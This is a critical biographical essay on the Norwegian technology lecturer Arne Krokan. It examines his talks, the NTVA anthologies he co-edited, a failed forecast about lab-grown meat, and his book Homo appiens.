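Krokan seems to have built his public role mainly through his books and the several hundred lectures he mentioned in the author note to *Digital læring* (Krokan, 2017). Even 300 lectures over fifteen years would be 20 a year, on top of his university work. By 2021 he introduced himself as a professor, author, lecturer, and passionate beekeeper and brewer.

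He also had a blog and used the name @arnek on social media. Around 2017 he listed both on his slides, along with his email address and phone number, so listeners could read more or book another talk. His author notes from 2017 and 2021 mention no newspaper columns, consulting clients or company boards. The only board seat on record is at NTVA.

Some of his readers were in business and government. The publisher's page for Krokan's 2018 book on platforms lists endorsements from the magazine Innomag, NTVA and Anita Krohn Traaseth of the state agency Innovation Norway. NTVA's endorsement was not neutral, since Krokan had helped edit one of its books the year before.

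### How he built a talk

Krokan's slides for *Deling plattform tillit* begin with a list of sixteen topics, including the internet of things, nanotechnology, hydrogen storage and 3D printing. The last is vulnerability. The list looks very much like the contents of NTVA's 2017 book. The sixth and seventh topics, "Platforms and social media" and "Digital learning", are the titles of his chapters 7 and 8.

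He then turned to his diagram of technology, organisation and society. Next to it he listed what he thought would change: production, infrastructure, work processes, management and skills. He later added the platform to the diagram, and then moved on to artificial intelligence with an example about American elections. According to his slide, if you pass more sedans than pickup trucks on a 15-minute drive through a city, there is an 88% chance that it will vote for a Democrat in the next presidential election.

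The sentence comes from a study that Timnit Gebru, Li Fei-Fei and colleagues released in 2017, so the talk dates from that year or later. They wanted a faster and cheaper supplement to the American Community Survey, a door-to-door survey that costs more than 250 million dollars a year. They collected 50 million Google Street View images from 200 cities and trained software to recognise the make, model and year of each car. The software found 22 million cars, about 8% of the US total. The researchers matched the cars in some places with known figures for income, education, race and voting, then used the pattern to estimate those figures elsewhere.

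Krokan quoted only half of the result. Where pickups outnumbered sedans, the city had an 82% chance of voting Republican.

His slide heading, "Election polls in a new way", was an overstatement. The researchers compared cars with votes from the 2008 election, which was already over. People also keep their cars for years, so counting cars could hardly detect a swing in the last month of a campaign. And most large American cities vote Democratic, so guessing "Democrat" every time would also be right more often than not.

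The study is better evidence for the less optimistic point that software can estimate a neighbourhood's income, race and politics from pictures taken for another purpose. It can't predict how the owner of a particular sedan votes, but a company or government may find the neighbourhood average useful enough.

Krokan ended his presentation with two jokes. One slide read "Technology + society = *sant*" (true), which is how Norwegian children write that two people are in love. The last slide used the language of a revival meeting to present him as "@arnek and the Norwegian Digital Mission" and tell the audience what they had been witnesses to. He evidently knew that he sounded a little like a preacher.

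### Three books for the general public

Krokan also reached the public through NTVA. In spring 2016 the academy held a series of meetings in Trondheim called "Technology changes society", and the discussions led to a book, *Teknologien endrer samfunnet*. Krokan sat on the book's editorial committee with Asbjørn Rolstadås, who chaired it, and Lars Thomas Dyrhaug. About twenty experts wrote about their own fields without pay. In the foreword, the academy's president wrote that the book was for everyone interested in society, but especially for decision-makers in companies and public bodies.

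The president cited work by the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, which had concluded that the main problem was no longer inventing new technology but getting it into use, above all in small and medium-sized firms. Krokan told his own audiences something similar. The president also compared technological change to a great train of history, which readers could either board or watch from the platform. But he warned that some technologies that looked very promising would soon be obsolete.

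The first volume covered one technology at a time. For the second, in 2019, Rolstadås and colleagues asked people from business, research and public administration how they thought digital technology would affect their own sectors. The five people credited with the book were Krokan, Rolstadås, Dyrhaug, Gunnar Sand and the sociologist Per Morten Schiefloe.

The third volume, from 2021, is about daily life. Its 27 chapters cover subjects such as home offices, privacy, robot journalists, e-sports and filter bubbles, and NTVA made them free to download. Krokan was one of eight people named on the title page and helped write the first two chapters.

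The second of these was about schools. In *Hvis skolen ikke fantes* ("If School Did Not Exist"), Krokan and Syse retold a story by Isaac Asimov about children in 2155 who learn from a machine and can't believe that teachers were once human. It is an odd story to use in favour of change, because its heroine hates her machine and envies the children who used to go to school together.

### Human 3.0 and the end of the cow

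All eight wrote the opening chapter, "Menneske 3.0" ("Human 3.0"): Krokan, Geir Egil Dahle Øien, Monica Rolfsen, Rolstadås, Sand, Henrik Syse, Lisa Marie Husby and Tor Inge Waag. It covers the history of railways and hierarchies and includes a bold forecast about food.

Krokan and colleagues divided the history of food into three waves and thought the third had just begun. In the first, people lived on what they could find in nature. In the second, they bred plants and animals to suit themselves. In the third, food production would move from fields and barns into laboratories, where companies would make meat and milk from stem cells and nutrients.

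The figures came from RethinkX, an American think tank, which expected the new meat to cost a fifth as much as ordinary meat in 2030 and a tenth as much in 2035. It based this on the cost of scaling up existing technology, outside conditions and how consumers would respond. According to the chapter, a cow turns only 4% of what it consumes into meat, whereas the new methods would convert 40–80%. People would switch because of the price, and 70% of all beef eaten in 2030 would come from the new methods. The number of cows in the United States might halve, and most traditional farming would go bankrupt.

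RethinkX made its 2019 forecast for the American market, though the chapter gives the 70% figure without naming a country. The forecast now looks badly wrong. American regulators approved the first cultivated chicken in 2023, and in January 2024 Israel became the first country to approve cultivated beef. But by the end of 2025, seven American states had banned or suspended sales of cultivated meat. Plant-based meat, which is much easier to find, accounted for only around 1% of what Americans spent on meat in shops, and its sales had been falling for several years. The American cattle herd shrank from about 95 million animals in 2019 to about 87 million in 2025, but mainly because of drought and high costs, and beef became more expensive than ever.

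The conversion figures help explain how the forecast could seem reasonable. If a cow uses 4% of its feed and a factory uses 40–80%, the factory is 10 to 20 times as efficient. But this makes the meat cheaper only if the inputs cost about the same, and they don't. Cows eat grass and have an immune system, while cells in a tank need purified nutrients and sterile equipment, because a few bacteria can ruin the whole batch. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird estimated that even a large factory would spend about 37 dollars to produce a kilo of cultivated meat. Ground beef cost around 13 dollars a kilo in American shops in 2025, so a fifth of that would be less than 3 dollars.

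The authors also mixed up the technologies. They gave Impossible Foods as an example of a company already making burgers from stem cells, but its burgers are mainly soy, with an ingredient from genetically modified yeast that makes them taste more like meat. To readers who found the forecast utopian, they pointed out that factories already made vanilla flavouring and insulin. Those are single substances, whereas a steak consists of muscle, fat and connective tissue in a particular structure, and people consume far more of it than of either.

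The forecast came from RethinkX, and Krokan was one of eight people responsible for repeating it. But they introduced the passage as a description of what would most likely happen in the near future, and they included no competing forecast alongside it.

They also generalised too quickly from the pandemic. They wrote that Google, Facebook and the Norwegian telecom company Telenor would allow permanent home working, since it often led to higher productivity and less sick leave. They were right that some of the change would last, as office life did not return to what it had been in 2019. But Google called most of its office staff back for about three days a week in 2022, and Facebook's owner, Meta, did the same in 2023.

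Another problem is Krokan's use of the word "platform". Elsewhere he used it for digital services such as the App Store. In this chapter it also covers steam engines, printing presses, railways, electricity and the telephone, because all of them are infrastructure that people can use for many purposes. This gives him a neat history of three generations of platforms, but it makes it harder to see what is new about the digital platform society, because if the railway was a platform, industrial society was already a platform society.

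The chapter is better when it sticks to concrete cases. One is about Erik Storli, a 20-year-old from Bodø who worked for the grocery chain Rema. He noticed that the iPhone's camera light could be used as a torch, wrote an app for it and became a millionaire. Apple later built the same function into the phone. The case shows how an app store can make an outsider rich and how easily the store's owner can take over his idea.

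### *Homo appiens*

Krokan took up many of the same subjects in a book of his own, *Homo appiens* (2023), whose title combines *Homo sapiens* with "app". The publisher dates the book to 2023, but it was probably out by 2022, when *Forskerforum*, a magazine for Norwegian researchers, reviewed it.

According to the reviewer, Andreas Ervik, the main argument is that technology makes life ever more convenient for the individual, while society as a whole becomes more complex. For example, paying a bill on a phone takes a few seconds, but only if the bank, the phone company, the app store and the electronic ID service all work at once. Hardly any customer knows how they fit together, and a fault in one can stop millions of payments.

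The convenience also has drawbacks for individuals. In the foreword to the 2021 anthology by Rolstadås and colleagues, Torbjørn Digernes remarked that everyone had become a bank clerk, doing work that someone behind a counter used to do. Most people are happy with this change, but those who can't use the digital services have lost the help they got at the counter and gained nothing in return.

Ervik called the argument as simple as it was elegant, and he thought Krokan was very good at comparing platforms with traditional mass media. He described search engines, social media and recommendation algorithms as filtering and shaping how the "app human" experiences the world. These comments come from the publisher's page, and publishers quote the favorable parts of reviews. They are good evidence that Ervik liked the main idea, but he may have had objections to the rest.

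The contents list from Cappelen Damm shows that Krokan reused "Menneske 3.0" as a heading and gave food a whole chapter, this time with a section on plant- and insect-based substitutes. Artificial intelligence and robots get about three pages in a chapter called "A complex world", straight after a section on political paralysis. This order suggests that he saw automation partly as something politicians were failing to deal with.

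The same chapter has two sections on model power (*modellmakt*), an idea that the Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten published in 1973. Bråten was interested in why people could be included in discussions and still have little influence. Suppose a company invites its workers to discuss a new computer system. The managers have a detailed picture of how the system works and what it is for, and the workers don't. The workers ask for more information, but all they get is in the managers' terms. The more they learn, the more they think like the managers, and the managers' control grows. Bråten's remedy was to look for rival models, for example by bringing in outsiders or widening the question under discussion.

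Krokan linked model power to conspiracy theories. Someone who accepts that the authorities are hiding the truth will take each official denial as further proof, so more information from the authorities does not help. Model power also applies to popular lecturers. A manager who has no theory of digital change and hears a good talk about the end of industrial society may well adopt the speaker's theory, which is a reason to listen to more than one speaker.

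Krokan named his chapter on benefits and harms after the western *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. It spends about three pages on the good and about ten on the bad and the ugly. One section covers negative external effects, meaning harm to people outside a deal, such as the neighbours of a flat on Airbnb. Another covers false positives and false negatives, the two ways an automatic check can go wrong.

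False positives are a bigger problem than most people expect. A welfare agency might check 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are cheating. If its software catches 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people, it will flag 950 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so about five out of six suspects will have done nothing wrong. If the agency raises the threshold for flagging someone, it will accuse fewer innocent people but miss more cheats.

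Krokan wrote the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so its pages on AI cover an earlier generation of the technology. Too few of his statements about AI from 2023 to 2026 are on record to tell whether chatbots have changed his views.
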